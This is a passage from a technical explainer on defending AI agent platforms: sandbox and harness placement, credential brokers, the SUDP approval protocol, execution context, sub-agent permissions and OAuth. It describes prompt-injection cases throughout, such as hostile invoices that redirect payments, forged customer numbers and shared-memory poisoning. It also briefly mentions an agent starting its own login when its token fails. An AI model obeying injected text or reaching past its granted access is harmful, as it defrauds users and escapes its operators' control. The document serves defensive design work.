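| Browser Use on AgentCore | Inside | The same, plus the saved workspace, the logging role and public websites | Real API keys, the database and other executions |
| Managed Agents | Outside | Mounted files, connected code repositories and environment variables; the whole internet by default, or allowed hosts in limited mode | The harness, the session log and stored credentials |
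| Azure SRE Agent | Outside | Files in the micro-VM, secrets that tools return as data, and approved operations at allowed destinations | The harness, its policy and platform credentials |
| OpenShell | Inside | Files and destinations the policy allows; if the supervisor also falls, the credentials sent to that sandbox | The gateway and its stored policies |
| Sidecar proposal | Beside the sidecar, untrusted | Any action the sidecar approves, including one approved on false context | The central policy |

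When the harness runs outside the sandbox, an attacker can also influence the model without reaching the harness. The harness passes text from the sandbox to the model, and that text can contain new instructions. For example, a script that reports invoice totals could add a false note about a supplier's bank account. The harness would still be working correctly, but the model might act on the note with a tool the sandbox can't use.

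### The costs

Moving the harness away from the sandbox adds a network trip to each tool call, which Rivet puts at roughly 10 milliseconds within one data centre. For the bookkeeper's hundred rounds, this would add about a second, which is small compared with the time the model takes to produce a hundred responses. Chase notes that the delay can add up for agents that run many small commands. Browser Use has a similar delay because it sends requests through its control plane, and it now has to deploy three services instead of one. Cundric considers the extra delay negligible compared with the model's response time.

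An outside harness also has to keep running for hours on servers that companies restart whenever they release new code. In *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, Luzzardi describes how the software company Mendral handles this by saving the agent's progress after each turn. Mendral also suspends the sandbox whenever the agent isn't running a command, and can wake it in 25 milliseconds, while a cold start takes seconds. Rivet warns that on ordinary web servers, two requests for the same agent can reach different machines and start the agent's loop twice.

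Keeping the harness inside the sandbox avoids some of this work but adds other work. Every change to the harness means rebuilding the sandbox image, and the sandbox has to wake before the agent can do anything. A sleeping sandbox also can't start a scheduled task by itself, so if the bookkeeper wanted her invoices processed every Friday, something outside the sandbox would have to wake it.

Poor compatibility may be the biggest drawback of running the harness outside the sandbox. Most ready-made harnesses are built to read notes and instructions from files on the same machine as the code. Mendral's agent serves dozens of engineers at once, so it keeps shared notes in a database and makes them look like files. When the agent opens a note with the normal file tool, the harness fetches it from the database. But shell commands read the sandbox's actual disk, where the note doesn't exist. Mendral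 tells the agent not to use the shell for notes and scans its commands for attempts, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is completely reliable.

Compatibility problems have kept many developers from using a sandbox on their own computers. Ubl and Arora report that the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor offer sandboxed modes, but that few desktop users turn them on. They expect separation to be easier in the cloud, where a platform can build each virtual machine for the software the agent needs to run.

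## How can an agent use an account without holding its credentials?

Many agent platforms put a working credential on the machine where the agent runs. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure" and cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520.

A credential broker lets an agent use an account even though the agent's sandbox contains nothing that could be used to log in. Zhou and Zhang call this credential separation.

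### One bill's path through a broker

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant has read an invoice for $480, and a script in its sandbox is ready to add the bill to the ledger.

1. The script sends a request to the accounting service. Where the access token would normally go, the request has a placeholder, a string that no service accepts.
2. The broker intercepts the request, identifies the execution it came from and looks up the execution context.
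3. The broker checks whether this execution may use this destination and this operation. Adding a bill is allowed, but deleting a supplier might not be.
4. If the request passes, the broker replaces the placeholder with the bookkeeper's real token and forwards the request.
5. The accounting service checks the token and adds the bill. The broker returns the answer to the sandbox without the token.

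The accounting service needs no changes because it receives an ordinary request with an ordinary token. Someone who copied everything in the sandbox would get a placeholder that is useless on any other computer.

The agent gets a placeholder mainly because many command-line tools won't run without a credential. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes how an agent on Google's Gemini API sets its GitHub token to the word "dummy", which satisfies the tool's local check. A proxy outside the sandbox then substitutes the real token. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy for sandboxes on a developer's own computer.

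Products differ most in the third step. Some check only the destination, while others check the exact operation.

### Proxies that add headers

Vercel's broker is part of its sandbox firewall. A developer names a destination and the header to add to requests sent there, usually the one in which web services expect a token. The sandbox's requests are encrypted, so the firewall can't add the header until it can read them. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the firewall creates a certificate authority (an issuer of digital certificates) for each sandbox, which the sandbox is set up to trust. The firewall can then decrypt the request, add the header and open a new encrypted connection to the service.

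A developer can also restrict the token to certain paths and methods, for example to requests that add bills. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that a request that matches no rule still reaches an allowed domain, only without the token. The accounting service would normally refuse a request with no credential. But if the request carried a credential for an attacker's own account, the service might accept it, along with any data it contained. Ubl and Arora note that injected headers overwrite the sandbox's own. This prevents the substitution only when a request matches a rule, because the firewall doesn't inject headers into other requests. To block those other requests, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects them.

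Anthropic's Managed Agents can store a key as an environment variable, a named value that programs read from their surroundings. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the sandbox holds a placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the real key as a request leaves for one of the key's allowed hosts. Developers can limit the replacement to request headers. Otherwise, it also applies to the request body, which often contains material the agent is working on. If the agent saved a note containing the placeholder to an allowed service, the saved note would then contain the real key.

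These proxies only work for programs that send a credential unchanged. Some services, including Amazon's cloud, require the program to sign each request with the secret, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Vercel's firewall also can't add credentials to connections to Postgres databases.

### Vaults and tool proxies

With a header proxy, code in the sandbox writes the whole request except the credential. With Anthropic's MCP proxy, the agent only calls a tool, such as one for adding bills, and supplies the tool's inputs. The proxy receives the call along with a token tied to the session. It uses the token to look up the bookkeeper's credentials in a vault, then calls the external service itself. The agent can't perform an operation that none of its tools offers, so the protection depends on how narrow the tools are.

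Auth0's *Token Vault*, by contrast, gives the agent a short-lived access token, and the agent calls the service itself. The vault keeps the user's refresh token and uses it to obtain the access token. Auth0 says in its developer documentation that the agent "never handles third-party credentials directly", but this is true only of the refresh token. If a harness outside the sandbox receives the access token, code in the sandbox can't reach it. If the whole agent runs in the sandbox, the token is there too, and anyone who stole it could use it elsewhere until it expired.

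Companies can combine a tool proxy with a header proxy. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the harness, the agent's tools run in a Vercel sandbox, and Vercel's firewall attaches the credentials to the tools' requests.

### Microsoft's single-use handles

A header rule stays in force until someone changes it, so code in the sandbox can use the credential any number of times. Microsoft set much tighter limits for Azure SRE Agent. When a program such as `git` asks for a credential, it receives an opaque handle, a reference that only Microsoft's proxy can exchange for the actual credential.

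Each handle is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. If the agent is pushing code to a repository, the handle works only for that push and expires when the request is complete. It doesn't work for another repository, even one on the same site, and it can't be used to change the repository's settings.

The proxy attaches a short-lived credential only after all these checks pass. Developers didn't have to rewrite `git` or Azure's command-line tools, because the programs still request credentials in their usual way.

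### Where does Anthropic keep the Git token?

Managed Agents handles Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, separately from other tools. According to Anthropic's April 2026 engineering article, the company uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox during setup, then wires the token "into the local git remote" so the agent can push and pull code without handling the token.

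This description is ambiguous. A Git remote is the saved address of the hosted repository, and Git normally keeps it in a plain-text configuration file beside the code. If Anthropic wrote the token into that address, any program in the sandbox could read the token. That would contradict the article's statement that the tokens are never reachable from the sandbox.

In Anthropic's current documentation, *Accessing GitHub* states that the service uses the token to copy and push code, that its API never returns the token, and that developers can replace the token during a session. It doesn't specify where the token is stored or whether the sandbox can read it.

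*Managed Agents*, a guide on a third-party site that appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own, gives a clearer answer. According to the guide, the token never enters the container; a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to Git requests after they leave the sandbox. The guide's examples use Claude Opus 4.7, so it is older than the current documentation, which uses Opus 5.5. The remote probably leads to this proxy, but a company with valuable code should ask Anthropic or inspect a test session.

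In Anthropic's cloud service for Claude Code, GitHub credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers and never enter the session's virtual machine, according to *Claude Code on the web*. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that the Git program in the machine has a limited credential, which a proxy verifies and swaps for the real token. The proxy also lets the agent push only to the branch it is working on and limits its GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session.

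### Who renews an expired token?

Access tokens often expire while an agent is still working, so some part of the platform has to use the refresh token to get a new access token. Azure SRE Agent does this outside the virtual machine. In Managed Agents, Anthropic does it for services that use OAuth, if the developer has stored the refresh token in the vault.

If the refresh token were in the sandbox, the access token's short life would offer little protection, because code there could keep using the refresh token to get new access tokens. Some services also require the application to prove its identity with a client secret. Anthropic's vault stores that secret with the refresh token, so anyone who copied the vault's contents would have both.

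The address where Anthropic sends refresh requests is also sensitive, because each request contains the refresh token. Developers can't change this address after creating the credential. Otherwise, someone with permission to edit the credential could redirect the refresh token to another server.

Token renewal can also fail, and an agent without a working token may start its own login, as in Microsoft's GitHub incident. Managed Agents notifies the developer's application of the failure, so the agent doesn't have to find a credential itself. The application can then request the cause from Anthropic. If the user has withdrawn the grant or the authorization server has rejected the refresh token, the application should prompt the user to reconnect the account. If the authorization server is temporarily unavailable, the application can wait and retry.

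### What a broker doesn't prevent

A broker stops code in the sandbox from stealing a token, but the code can still misuse the token during the run. Even with Microsoft's handles, the bank account change requested in the hostile invoice would go through if the platform had approved that operation.

The people who instruct an agent can also misuse a credential. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, a proxy keeps stored credentials out of the sandbox. But Anthropic's *Security and data* warns that anyone in a channel can ask Claude to use that channel's credentials, so every member can read or change whatever the connected account can.

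Secrets can also enter the sandbox as ordinary data. An agent may run an Azure command to retrieve a database password, or read a log file that contains a key someone left there by mistake. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them. This would have helped with the customer credential that one of Microsoft's agents saved to memory. But the filter catches only secrets it recognizes, and a secret may already be in the sandbox by the time the filter runs. The bookkeeper's mailbox is harder to protect because password-reset links and login codes arrive as normal mail, which the assistant has to read to do its job.

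A broker can even help expose a new credential. Anthropic replaces placeholders with stored secrets in outgoing requests but doesn't remove credentials from the responses, so if a program uses a stored secret to obtain a temporary token from a service, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make such exchanges themselves and store the token in the vault.

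Finally, a broker stores many users' credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Thieves have already taken stored tokens from one AI vendor. Encrypting the credentials helps if a thief copies only the database, but not if the decryption key is stored with it. A broker that works unattended must also be able to decrypt the credentials itself, so an attacker who controls the broker can usually decrypt them too.

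### Approving one operation at a time

Yu and colleagues propose a broker that can't unlock the credentials by itself. In their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, or SUDP, a custodian stores the credentials in encrypted form, and it needs a key from the user's passkey to decrypt them. A passkey is a login credential on a phone, laptop or security key that the user unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint. To add the $480 bill, the protocol would work as follows:

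1. The assistant makes its usual request, with a reference in place of the token. Software outside the agent's control converts the request into a standard description, *o*. This covers the action, the credential, details such as the supplier and amount, an expiry time, and how many times the custodian may carry out the action.
2. The custodian creates a random value, *r*, which works once and expires within minutes. It sends *o* and *r* to the bookkeeper's device.
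3. The device shows her the description. If she approves, her passkey signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). Here H is a hash function, which reduces any input to a short fingerprint, ‖ means joining pieces of data together, and the label is a fixed text that marks the signature's purpose. The same approval also produces a key, *W*.
4. The device sends the description, the signature and *W* to the custodian through an encrypted channel. The custodian recomputes β and checks the signature. If it is valid, the custodian uses *W* to unlock a second key, which decrypts the stored credentials. It then sends the request with the ledger token and returns only the result to the assistant.

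If malicious code changed the supplier or the amount after the bookkeeper approved, H(*o*) would change and the signature would no longer match. The random value prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. Microsoft's handle also covers a single operation, but the platform grants it, whereas SUDP requires the user's signature. A thief who copied the custodian's storage would get encrypted credentials without the key to decrypt them.

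Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. Four concern the agent and its requests: the user authorized every operation, the custodian performs only the authorized operation, the operation stays within the approved limits, and a compromised agent can't obtain the credential. Two more limit the damage from stolen storage and old keys. The seventh, protecting credentials in the custodian's memory while it uses them, requires special hardware. Yu and colleagues also reviewed the public documentation of four existing credential managers and proxies, and found that none of these systems tied the user's authorization to a specific operation.

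The proof assumes that the description is complete. If a description of a payment left out the recipient's account number, someone could change the number without invalidating the signature. People who deploy SUDP would have to get such details right for every service their agents use.

The software adds little delay. In a test on one machine, a request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct request. But the test used a simulated passkey and no human, and the largest burden is probably the human attention that approvals require. The bookkeeper could reduce it by approving a dozen bills as one list with a single signature, which SUDP allows. For low-risk actions such as reading mail, she could sign a standing grant that permits repeated use until it expires. The custodian would then have to keep *W* for as long as the grant lasted, so an attacker who broke into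 its memory during that time could unlock the credentials. Yu and colleagues leave the burden of approvals in realistic agent work for future study.

SUDP also can't correct a bad decision by the user. If the hostile invoice leads the assistant to propose a new bank account for a supplier, the bookkeeper's device will display the change accurately, and the custodian will carry it out if she signs. She may well sign, since most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts missed the dangerous command.

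## How does the platform know whose task a request belongs to?

A request to add a $480 bill contains a supplier, an amount and a date. Nothing in it shows whether the bookkeeper asked for this work, or whether the assistant may still do it. The control plane finds that out from the execution context, the record it creates when an execution starts. For the bookkeeper's invoices, the record might look like this:

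| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Execution identifier | `run-4821` | Links every request, result and log entry to this run |
| User | The bookkeeper, at her company | Determines whose grants the broker may use |
| Agent and version | Invoice assistant, version 3.2 | Identifies the program and instructions behind each action |
| Task | Enter this month's supplier invoices and confirm them by reply | Gives the control plane something to compare actions with |
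| Permitted tools and scopes | Search mail, add bills, reply to suppliers; scopes to read mail, send mail and write bills | Rules out everything else |
| Spending limit | $5 for running the agent, $6,000 in new bills | Limits the cost of a loop or a mistake |
| Expiry | Two hours after the start | Ends the authority even if nobody remembers to |
| Parent execution | None | For a sub-agent, identifies the run that started it |

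Most of these fields are easy to compare with a request. The task is harder to compare because it is written as a sentence, which can be ambiguous. For example, "this month's supplier invoices" doesn't make clear whether to include a bill dated last month. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a similar record, a signed "authorization envelope", that makes the task easier to check. Whoever starts the session declares in advance which resources and types of action the task needs and which resources are off limits. The model does not help write this declaration.

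### Why the agent doesn't supply its own context

If the agent filled in the user's name on each request, text in a hostile invoice could lead it to enter the finance director's name, and the control plane would then apply the director's permissions.

Browser Use's control plane looks up the session from the token the agent sends with each request, so the agent has no field in which to claim a different user. *Nexus* (2026), a design from Nexilume Research for agents that work across cloud servers, computers and phones, has a similar safeguard. If a caller fills in any of the fields reserved for the execution context, Nexus replaces those values with its own.

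A session identifier alone doesn't establish whose task a request belongs to. On Amazon's AgentCore, the caller selects a session by supplying its identifier. AgentCore checks the identifier's format but not whether it belongs to the caller, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*. A company may use one backend identity to call AgentCore for all its customers. If that backend accepted session identifiers from customers' browsers, one customer could send a request into another's session by supplying that session's identifier.

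AWS relies on the company's backend to record which session belongs to which user, and advises that the backend derive the identifier from the signed-in user. For sensitive deployments, it recommends a separate cloud identity for each user or group of customers. Separate identities would also make the logs more useful, because AWS records which identity called which session, and with one shared identity every entry shows the same caller.

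A recent change to MCP leaves more of this work to the people who build tools. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) explains that the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 removed its session header, so each request must now be self-contained. A server that needs to keep state between calls can give the agent a handle, which the agent sends back as a tool argument. Backslash Security, a security vendor, points out that this handle is visible to the model and that the protocol does not tie it to a user. The server therefore has to check on each call that the handle belongs to the signed-in user.

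### Tools already tied to one customer

Tool arguments can cause the same problem. Suppose the accounting provider runs an assistant for all its customers, with a tool called `list_bills(customer_number, month)`. The model fills in both arguments, so an injection could lead it to enter a competitor's customer number. If the tool can access every customer's bills, it will return the competitor's.

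A safer tool is `list_bills(month)`. The model chooses the month, and the control plane adds the bookkeeper's customer number from the execution context after the model produces the call. Ubl and Arora recommend this kind of narrow tool. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes a setting that makes the tool server take the user and customer identifiers from the user's sign-in token.

The component that applies the restriction also matters. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one agent that serves both a Sales and a Finance department. The agent can't read the customer table under its own identity, so it has to exchange the user's signed token for credentials that last 15 minutes and are tagged with the user's department. Amazon's access rules then let it read only that department's rows. If an injection led the agent to request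 Finance records while working for a salesperson, the request would fail.

Document search in the same system is weaker, because the agent's own code adds the department filter. AWS acknowledges this and suggests separate document stores for companies that need stricter isolation.

Binding works only for values the platform knows in advance. The bookkeeper's assistant still has to take suppliers and amounts from the invoices, so a malicious invoice can influence both.

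### What a run leaves on the machine

The machine that runs the agent needs some context too, if only a session token. Browser Use's February 2026 design put the token in the machine's environment variables, and the startup program then deleted it from them. Otherwise, every script the model wrote could have read the token, because programs normally pass their environment variables to any program they start. The context applied to the whole machine, which suited a machine that served a single session.

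In the later design, each request to run the agent includes the context for that run. Cundric explains that two runs on the same machine can have entirely different contexts, and that neither context persists after its request returns. The platform can therefore give the second run narrower permissions without starting a new machine.

The agent's work persists in the session's workspace, which holds files and a small database of the agent's state. If one run saved a note based on a hostile invoice, the next run could read it despite starting with a fresh context. Browser Use gives each session its own workspace, so the note wouldn't reach another session. But it could influence a later task in the same session, perhaps one with wider permissions.

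### When several people share an agent

A company may want one assistant for everyone who works on its accounts. If that assistant uses the same tools and credentials for everyone, it becomes a confused deputy: a clerk who lacks the finance director's access can get the assistant to use that access for them.

In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft prepares a different environment for each caller before the model starts reasoning. Readers can observe the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators can manage shared settings, and only administrators can approve or delegate highly privileged actions. The caller's role determines which memory the agent can read or write, which credentials the proxy may attach, and which tools the platform connects, so an injection can't get the agent to use a tool that was never connected.

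Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. An administrator can still lend the agent temporary permissions through a message that appears when it lacks permission for a command, and the result shows who granted them. If the administrator's own permissions don't cover the command, it fails. Ordinary users see the same message with the buttons disabled.

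Shared memory can bypass these limits even when no one borrows a credential. Suppose a junior clerk who has no permission to pay anyone tells the assistant that a certain supplier's bills never need a second check, and the assistant saves this as a general rule. When the finance director later asks it to pay outstanding bills, the assistant uses the director's authority to pay that supplier without the check. Microsoft warns that shared connectors, skills and other configuration can let one user influence another's tasks in the same way.

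Controlling who can write to shared memory is therefore as important as controlling who can read it. Microsoft's roles cover both, but Microsoft has published no measurements of how well they work. Restricting who can write also limits whom the assistant can learn from, and teams share an assistant partly so that it can learn from everyone.

### Asana's cross-customer exposure

Asana, which makes project-management software, failed to keep its customers' data separate in 2025. Its MCP server let customers connect AI tools to their Asana data. According to BeyondMachines, the server had contained a logic flaw since its release on 1 May. Asana discovered the flaw on 4 June and, as Lyons reported for The Register, took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. It warned customers that the bug could have exposed some of their information to other users of the server.

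Security Boulevard (2025) reported Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. No outside attacker was involved, but the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files.

Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error, so it is unclear whether the server looked up the wrong organization, returned one customer's stored results to another, or failed in some other way. The exposure was limited to what each user's existing permission level allowed, which suggests that the checks on individual users kept working while the separation between organizations failed.

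Fixing the server couldn't remove data that other customers' AI tools had already received. UpGuard quotes Asana's advice to "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization." Security Boulevard also recommended auditing AI-generated summaries, since an assistant could have copied another company's data into one.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent can start other agents. The bookkeeper's assistant might use one sub-agent to read invoices and another to enter bills. Each would have its own execution context, with the assistant's execution as its parent. If both received all of the assistant's permissions, the sub-agent that reads invoices, some of which may be hostile, could also write to the ledger.

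In Muruaga's design, software outside the model calculates what each sub-agent may do. A scope has four parts: the resources *R*, types of action *A* and classes of data *D* that an agent may use, and a set *X* of pairs of actions that it may not combine. When a parent with scope 1 starts a sub-agent whose role has scope 2, the sub-agent gets:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The platform keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, along with every prohibition from either. For example, if the invoice reader's role covers the mailbox and a shared drive, but the assistant may use only the mailbox and the ledger, the reader gets only the mailbox.

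Each resource also has a score for the damage its misuse could cause, and each agent has a budget for such damage. A sub-agent's total budget can't exceed its parent's, and whatever the parent has used counts against it. Since a sub-agent can't have more permissions or more remaining budget than its parent, it can't reach a resource that its parent couldn't. Muruaga proves this for chains of any length. A test implementation gave the expected result in all 99 scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps.

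*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that a platform should evaluate such chains continuously while the agents run, and can set a maximum length.

In the invoice example in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026), a coordinating agent may hand work to a specialist "invoice clerk" agent but may not use the clerk's tool itself. Muruaga's formula wouldn't permit this, because the clerk has a permission that its parent lacks. When a scripted coordinator selected the tool directly, the runtime refused. Neither a person's approval nor a parent agent's permissions could substitute for the acting agent's own authority. A coordinator compromised by prompt injection could still instruct the clerk to misuse the tool, and the clerk's own limits would have to prevent that.

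### Remembering what the run has already done

The set *X* covers harm from combining permitted actions, such as reading confidential documents and then sending external mail. Muruaga's gateway records the session's actions and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also block longer sequences.

Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The test used 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack work. The gateway reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of work and the attack, to zero. It reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

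The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. In a separate test, it lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

These results depend on a complete list of forbidden pairs. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct attacks succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action.

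The bookkeeper's task would be difficult for this design because the assistant has to both read and send mail. Muruaga allows a forbidden pair of actions when the declared task needs both. The ban would then no longer stop the assistant from sending one supplier's prices to another.

The history also covers only one session. In Muruaga's tests, an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another. A persistent workspace or shared memory could make such an attack easier by carrying the data between sessions.

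### Limits that several agents share

The bookkeeper's context has two spending limits because running an agent and acting through it cost money in different ways. Browser Use's cost cap limits the cost of running the agent. Nexus also limits this cost by reserving an authorized amount before each piece of work. The agent later reports what the work cost. Nexus accepts the report only if the cost is within that amount, then releases the remainder. If the agent sends the same report twice while the work is pending, Nexus detects the duplicate.

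The $6,000 limit on new bills is harder to enforce when sub-agents work in parallel. If two of them each check their bills against the full limit, they could enter $12,000 together. Muruaga's proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares each agent only with its parent. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of a shared limit before each action. The control plane has to check the remaining amount and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last $480.

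If the ledger doesn't respond to a request to add the $480 bill, the bill may or may not have been added. The control plane should keep the $480 reserved until the outcome is confirmed. Giving each operation a fixed identifier lets the ledger recognize a retry, provided the ledger supports such identifiers. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the bill into two of $240, for example, and neither would match the original identifier.

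### Withdrawing permission during a run

Suppose the bookkeeper withdraws the assistant's permissions halfway through a run. If the platform relied on a copy of the context from the start of the run, the withdrawal would have no effect until the copy expired. Signing the context wouldn't help, because a genuine context can still be out of date.

Nexilume Research tested this with six pairs of runs in which an agent had to read a file and then write one. Once the read was in the queue, the experimenters withdrew the agent's file permissions in one run of each pair and reaffirmed them in the other. They also restarted the program on the user's computer in both runs, so that the interruption couldn't explain any difference. All six runs with reaffirmed permissions finished. The other six completed the read but never issued a write command, even though the agent still had its original context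 with full permissions.

The test separates the agent's stored context from its current authority, and only the current authority determined whether the agent could write. But six pairs of a simple file task can't show how reliable this is in general, and *Nexus* makes these live checks only on some of its execution paths.

Revocation can't undo the completed reads. Zhou and Zhang explain that its effect depends on how far an operation has progressed. The control plane can block a read that hasn't started. Once the agent has the data, the platform has to control how the agent uses and shares it. If a request has already gone to the ledger, only the accounting provider can stop it.

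Browser Use can stop a whole running session, and its control plane then rejects further requests that use the session's token. A presigned URL issued earlier would probably still work until it expired, because the sandbox uses it directly with Amazon's storage.

Revocation is also complicated when several people share a sub-agent. If the bookkeeper withdraws her permission, a colleague's run may still have a valid claim to the sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, VERA, that removes one link in the chain of delegation but keeps the sub-agent available as long as another independent link is valid.

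### Actions that outlive their approval

An agent may prepare an action long before carrying it out. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a confirmation to a supplier on Friday evening, and the assistant queues it for Monday. Over the weekend, the supplier's contact might change, or the company might remove the bookkeeper's access.

Nexus treats a queued request as a request for new work. Before starting the work, the platform checks the user's access, the execution context and the available funds again, so a queued request isn't guaranteed to run or to cost a set amount. If the agent asks the user a question and it expires without an answer, Nexus doesn't treat that as approval.

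Muruaga focuses on the approval. The gateway scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data are. An action that scores above a set threshold needs an approval token that works once, expires and is valid only in one session. As in SUDP, a hash ties the approval to the exact details of the action. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway refused expired tokens, already used tokens and tokens whose parameters had changed.

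Such a token fixes the details of the action but not the circumstances in which the bookkeeper approved it. The queued confirmation could match its approval exactly and still go to someone who left the supplier on Saturday. Zhou and Zhang propose recording which version of the grant authorized each operation and checking whether that version is still valid. This would detect that the bookkeeper had lost access, but the control plane would also have to look up the supplier's address again on Monday to detect the changed contact.

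## How does a user pass limited permission to an agent through OAuth?

The execution context is the platform's internal record. The accounting provider receives only a request and an access token, so the bookkeeper has to connect her accounting account to the platform before the assistant can add any bills. She does this once, in her browser.

### Connecting the accounting service

A user usually gives an application limited permission through OAuth's authorization-code flow. The authorization server sends the browser a short-lived code instead of a token, and the application exchanges the code for a token over a direct connection. An extension called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) stops an attacker from using a stolen code.

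In this example, the OAuth application is the platform's control plane. The model takes no part in the flow.

1. The control plane generates a long random string, *v*, and keeps it secret. It computes a fingerprint of the string, *c*, and sends the bookkeeper's browser to the accounting provider's authorization server with *c*, the platform's identifier, the requested scopes and a return address. This message doesn't prove who sent it, because anyone can construct such a link. It only states the request and commits the sender to *v*.
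2. The bookkeeper signs in and approves. This proves to the authorization server that someone who can sign in as her agreed to these scopes for this application.
3. The server sends the browser back to the platform with a code. The code proves that the server recorded an approval. It doesn't prove that whoever holds it is entitled to it, because it has passed through the browser.
4. The control plane sends the code, *v* and its own client credentials directly to the server. The credentials prove which application is asking. The server computes the fingerprint of *v* and compares it with *c*, and a match proves that the same party started the flow.
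5. The server returns an access token and a refresh token, and the control plane stores both.
6. When the assistant later adds the $480 bill, the broker attaches the access token. The token proves to the accounting service that a grant for adding bills exists. It doesn't prove that the bookkeeper asked for this bill.

*Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) introduced PKCE in response to attacks on phone apps. A malicious app could register itself as a handler for another app's return address, receive the code and exchange it for a token. A client secret didn't help, because every copy of the app contained the secret and anyone could extract it. With PKCE, the malicious app can still receive the code, but it doesn't have *v*, so it can't exchange the code for a token.

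The fingerprint is *c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*)). SHA-256 is a hash function, and BASE64URL writes its output in characters that are safe in a web address. An attacker who sees *c* can't feasibly recover *v*, which has at least 43 characters. The standard also has a "plain" method in which *c* is the same as *v*, but this fails if the attacker can read the first message. The standard requires any application that can use the hash to do so.

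PKCE is useful even for a platform, which can protect a client secret better than a phone app can. Suppose an attacker stole the bookkeeper's code and inserted it into their own attempt to connect an account. The platform would send the *v* from the attacker's attempt, so the server would refuse the exchange. South notes that the MCP community has agreed to require OAuth 2.1 with PKCE.

### Tying a token to one service

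One authorization server may issue tokens for many services, so it needs to know where the platform will use each token. Campbell and colleagues add a `resource` parameter, in which the application gives the service's address. The authorization server should then make that service the token's audience.

The parameter can appear in the first message, where it applies to the whole grant, and in the code exchange, where it applies only to the token being issued. Suppose the accounting provider runs a ledger and an expenses service behind one authorization server. The bookkeeper could approve both at once, and the control plane could request a token for the ledger alone. Later, it could use the refresh token to get a token for the expenses service. Each access token would work for only one service, but the refresh token would still cover everything she approved, which is another reason to keep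 refresh tokens out of the sandbox.

Requesting one token for both services would give the assistant more permission than it needs, because the token carries every requested scope at every requested service. If the assistant has to write to the ledger but only read expenses, and the scopes are just `read` and `write`, the token also lets it write expenses.

An accounting provider usually serves many companies' books through the same interface. Campbell and colleagues advise including the part of the address that identifies the customer in the `resource` parameter, so that a token for one company's ledger has the wrong audience for another's. But applications may omit the parameter. The authorization server can then refuse the request, use a default or process the request without tying it to a specific service.

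### Does the service see the user or the agent?

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al.) distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token names only the bookkeeper, so the service can't distinguish the assistant from her. A delegation token names both and identifies the assistant as acting for her. This lets the service treat the assistant differently from the bookkeeper and record which of them acted. Delegation doesn't by itself reduce what the assistant can do, since either kind of token can have narrow scopes and a short life.

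*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when a service can't tell an agent from its user. A researcher lets an agent use his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers, and the database service mistakes this for an attack and locks the account, so the researcher loses access too. If the service could recognize the agent, it could slow down the agent's downloads without affecting the researcher's access.

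South also wants delegation to replace impersonation, because services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which may prevent a service from identifying even the user.

The ordinary authorization-code flow falls between the two. Its token may contain a `client_id`, which identifies the application that requested the token, so the accounting provider can tell that a request came through the platform. But the platform may run hundreds of agents under one identifier. Chen and colleagues point out that OAuth has no standard way to mark a request as coming from an automated agent.

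### Exchanging one token for another

An application can exchange tokens it already has for one that identifies both the user and the agent. Suppose for now that the bookkeeper's company runs the ledger itself, so one authorization server has records of the bookkeeper, the assistant and the ledger. The control plane sends this server a subject token, which identifies the bookkeeper, and an actor token, which identifies the assistant. The request also specifies the ledger as the audience and permission to add bills as the scope.

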